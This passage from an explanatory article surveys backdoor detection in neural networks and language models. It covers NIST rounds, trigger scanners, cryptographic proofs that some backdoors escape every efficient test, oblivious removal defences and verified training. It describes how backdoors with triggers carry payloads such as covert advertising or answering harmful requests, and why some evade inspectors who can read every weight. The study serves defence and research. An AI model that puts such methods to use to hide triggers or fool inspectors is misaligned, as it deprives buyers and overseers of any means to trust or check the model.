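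SRI's method also looks for memorised text, by measuring how much more likely the end of a sequence becomes when the model is given the beginning. Both methods suited the round well because NIST had given the models fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses, which it later concluded made the backdoors very easy to detect. For instance, a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

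The round also had only 12 hidden models. If six of them were backdoored, a detector that typically misses 39% of backdoored models would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. The Purdue team's own tests are better evidence. They covered 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models that the team fine-tuned through the company's interface. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for trigger-inversion methods adapted for the comparison.

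NIST made the next language-model round harder by changing the payload. The triggered model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised an invented product. The advertisements varied with the question, and the model wrote some that were not in its training data. Searching for one memorised sequence is poorly suited to detecting this payload. The round isn't among the 17 for which Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results. They also describe backdoors that need no fixed trigger phrase or fixed response. In these, the trigger is a topic, such as computer science, and the payload is that the model answers harmful requests.

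In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that recovers triggers from language models (*The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a conversation, and the output often includes fragments of the poisoned data. The scanner then tests these fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.

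The Microsoft scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. The researchers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It needs access to the weights, so a customer who can reach a model only through a company's website can't scan it. It works best when a fixed trigger produces a fixed response, and it can miss backdoors whose output varies. It would also find less if the model hadn't memorised the poisoned examples word for word.

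DFBScanner has low error rates, but it doesn't fill this gap because it looks for one suspicious class in the last layer of an image classifier. In a language model, that layer has a set of weights for every token, and a payload such as insecure code can use thousands of ordinary tokens. Several methods can now find backdoors with a fixed phrase and a fixed response in models of moderate size, so the verdict that detection is obsolete is too strong for backdoors of that kind. It is closer to the truth for a backdoor like the advertisements, where a clean scan gives a buyer little reason to trust the model.

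## What cryptography proves about detecting backdoors

Detectors in the US programme often failed outside the conditions their designers had prepared for. Better engineering might fix that, or there might be a limit that no engineering can overcome. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no detector can catch every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

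### What "undetectable" means

Training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights, so an honest trainer who runs the same procedure twice gets two different models. An inspector therefore has no single correct model for comparison and has to judge which procedure a model came from. Let H be a model from the honest procedure, B one from a dishonest procedure, and T any test that flags some models as backdoored. Then

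advantage of T = | probability that T flags B − probability that T flags H |

A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5. One that flags both at the same rate has an advantage of 0 and is useless.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability for two kinds of inspector. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it with more than a negligible advantage over guessing when the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even when the inspector can read the whole model, including every weight. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting such as the length of a secret key. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n²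 or 1 over any other fixed power of n.

Both definitions allow a very slow test to succeed, for instance by trying every possible key. Statistical undetectability requires the honest and dishonest procedures to produce models with nearly the same probabilities, so no test does well however long it runs. The total variation distance measures how far apart the probabilities are, and it equals the largest advantage that any test can have. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart, and someone who sees one toss and has to guess which coin it was will be right at most 50.5% of the time. The same limit applies to an inspector who has to guess which of two procedures produced a single model, if the procedures are 0.01 apart.

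### The proofs of 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a black-box undetectable backdoor can be planted in a model produced by any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography rests on them. The backdoor's trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

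In the earlier example, about three million random tests gave a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger. If the chance were one in 2¹²⁸, a typical figure for a cryptographic key, the tester would need about 10³⁹ tests. Trigger inversion wouldn't help, because an efficient search that found the trigger could also forge signatures. The theorem doesn't give white-box undetectability, since an inspector who reads the weights may notice the part of the network that checks signatures. However, an inspector who found the backdoor this way still couldn't activate it.

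The second result proves white-box undetectability, but for far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and follows every step, tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect this, even with access to all the weights and the training data. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For another, it assumes that a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables is hard to find.

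This backdoor is easy to steal because its holder adds the same secret key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can subtract one version from the other to recover the key.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proofs work only for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended the idea to arbitrary networks and language models using obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works, but the method remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes separate work that gives language models backdoors no efficient search can trigger, even with access to the weights. An inspector might still be able to tell that those models had been altered, because the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable.

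### Deep networks with every weight visible

In July 2026 this kind of proof reached networks with many layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved their theorem for feedforward networks, which pass numbers from layer to layer without loops, under three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
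- The later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Any efficient training procedure that meets these conditions has a backdoored version whose models are within a total variation distance of about √(m/n) of the honestly trained ones. This distance is measured over the full list of weights, so it limits how well any test can tell the two kinds of model apart, however long the test runs.

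The backdoor gives its holder colliding inputs, which are two different inputs with unusually similar outputs. The holder can add a secret pattern to any input and barely change the output. Outsiders can't efficiently find any pair that collides nearly as closely, if lattice problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference the holder ever gets. They prove that it is at least about

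2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

If a million inputs are compressed to 10,000 numbers, and we ignore the theorem's constants and logarithms, the distance is 0.1, so an inspector who starts with even odds can be right at most 55% of the time. The strength is about 10²⁵ ÷ β, but β can grow quickly with depth. A common activation function shrinks negative numbers to a hundredth of their size, which can multiply β by 100 per layer. Ten such layers would leave a guaranteed strength of about 100,000, and 13 would leave less than 1, which guarantees the holder no advantage.

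A distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of roughly √(m/n), and that no test can do much better. Their result is still stronger than the 2022 one in another respect, because in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor an outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the key holder's.

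Both proofs assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve certain problems on lattices in general. If someone found such an algorithm, the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 might become detectable. The limit on detecting the 2026 backdoor would still hold, but outsiders might be able to find close collisions too.

Colliding inputs are very different from the payloads in earlier sections. The holder can change the input while keeping the model's output almost the same, but can't choose what that output is. The second input must also be the first plus a multiple of the secret pattern. At the face recognition door, this would let someone alter an employee's picture without losing the match, but not make a stranger's face match the employee's. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that collisions could produce false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. They also suggest a benign use, in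 which a trainer reveals the secret pattern to prove who made the model.

The theorem doesn't show that an attacker can hide a command such as "delete the files" in a deployed language model. Such models normally learn their first layer, which violates the first condition. Even ordinary classifiers usually violate the second, because their later layers compress the results to a few classes.

As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to turn small pictures of clothing into embeddings. When they altered a picture of an ankle boot, its embedding stayed much closer to the original's than another boot's did. The first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance that this backdoor is hard to detect. They left the exact distance for later work.

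They also found that, on a single random layer with 100 inputs, the secret pattern's output was a few hundred million times smaller than the best results of three search algorithms. The theorem does not cover a backdoor that strong, because a test given enough time could detect it. Whether an efficient test could do so is an open question.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can remove a backdoor that no test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

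Their simplest case is a task whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the line is 2x + 1 and the defender wants the answer at x = 0, where a backdoor may be active. The defender queries the model at two other points instead, say 3 and 5, gets 7 and 11, and draws a line through them. That line gives 1 at x = 0, regardless of what the backdoored model would have returned there. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so that a few bad answers don't matter.

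When there are many input variables, the defender picks random points on a line through the input. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker could corrupt most of the model's answers at these points only by making the model inaccurate in general. The buyer could notice that with a simple accuracy test.

The method magnifies small errors. In the example, an error of 0.1 in each answer could make the result wrong by 0.4. In the general theorem, the model's usual error must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the result. For a picture with 784 pixels, that is a factor of 15,680.

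Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results in 2024 for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender uses the suspect model only to learn which combinations of inputs matter. The defender then measures their effects on fresh data, so the repaired model is almost independent of anything the attacker did.

The defender needs to know something about the task but doesn't have to trust the model. These proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over the possible range and that the correct answers follow a simple kind of rule. Recognising road signs meets neither condition. The same study shows that no such method can work for every task with fewer resources than it takes to train a new model, and a buyer who could train a new model wouldn't need the suspect one.

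The 2022 study proposed a different remedy, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the correct answers vary smoothly, averaging cancels the effect of any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger.

### When a defender can win

Christiano and colleagues studied an easier task for the defender, who examines one input as it arrives and decides whether it is triggering a backdoor. They describe the problem as a game:

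1. The attacker chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed and an honest function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance selects an ordinary input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

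With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least a" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule outputs yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one.

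A rare trigger therefore helps the defender in this game, although it made random testing harder. The defender collects a limited number of inputs labelled by the suspect function and learns a new function from them. If triggers are rare enough, the sample probably contains none, so the new function should give the answer the suspect function would give without its backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, and if most of the new functions give a different answer from the suspect one, the input is probably a trigger. For this to work on a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

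Efficient defenders can use the same strategy whenever functions in the class can be learned efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that, if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits.

Decision trees with evenly distributed inputs have a very fast defence. A tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests and gives its answer at a "leaf". A random input has at most a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of reaching any particular leaf that is 30 or more tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf that deep is less than one in a million. A backdoor at a shallow leaf would affect too many other inputs, so the defender can flag inputs that reach unusually deep leaves.

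The attackers in earlier sections chose their own triggers, such as stickers and phrases, but in this game the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues need this condition because an attacker who chose the trigger could make the honest and backdoored cases look identical. Their positive results therefore don't carry over directly to the earlier attacks.

### Ordinary backdoors and verified training

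The impossibility proofs show that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but not that the backdoors people usually plant do. A scanner can catch most of those without contradicting the proofs.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned data. In such an attack, the model has to learn its rule for recognising triggers from examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

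Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer rarely has before an attack. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule of a known backdoor, not deciding whether a model has one. It doesn't apply to attacks that edit weights directly, such as Lazarus, or that tamper with the random numbers.

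A customer can guard against tampered random numbers by checking how the trainer produced the model. Existing cryptographic methods can prove that a computation was done correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that such a proof must cover the random numbers as well as the training steps, since their white-box backdoors change only the random numbers. The 2026 backdoor does too. The customer could supply the random numbers, require proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or have several independent servers generate them together.

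Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer and trainer must also agree on a procedure for the proof to check the training against, which suits a customer who is only renting computing power but not one who is paying for the trainer's expertise. The proof doesn't protect against poisoned data, because a trainer who runs the agreed procedure on poisoned documents will deliver a backdoored model with a valid proof.
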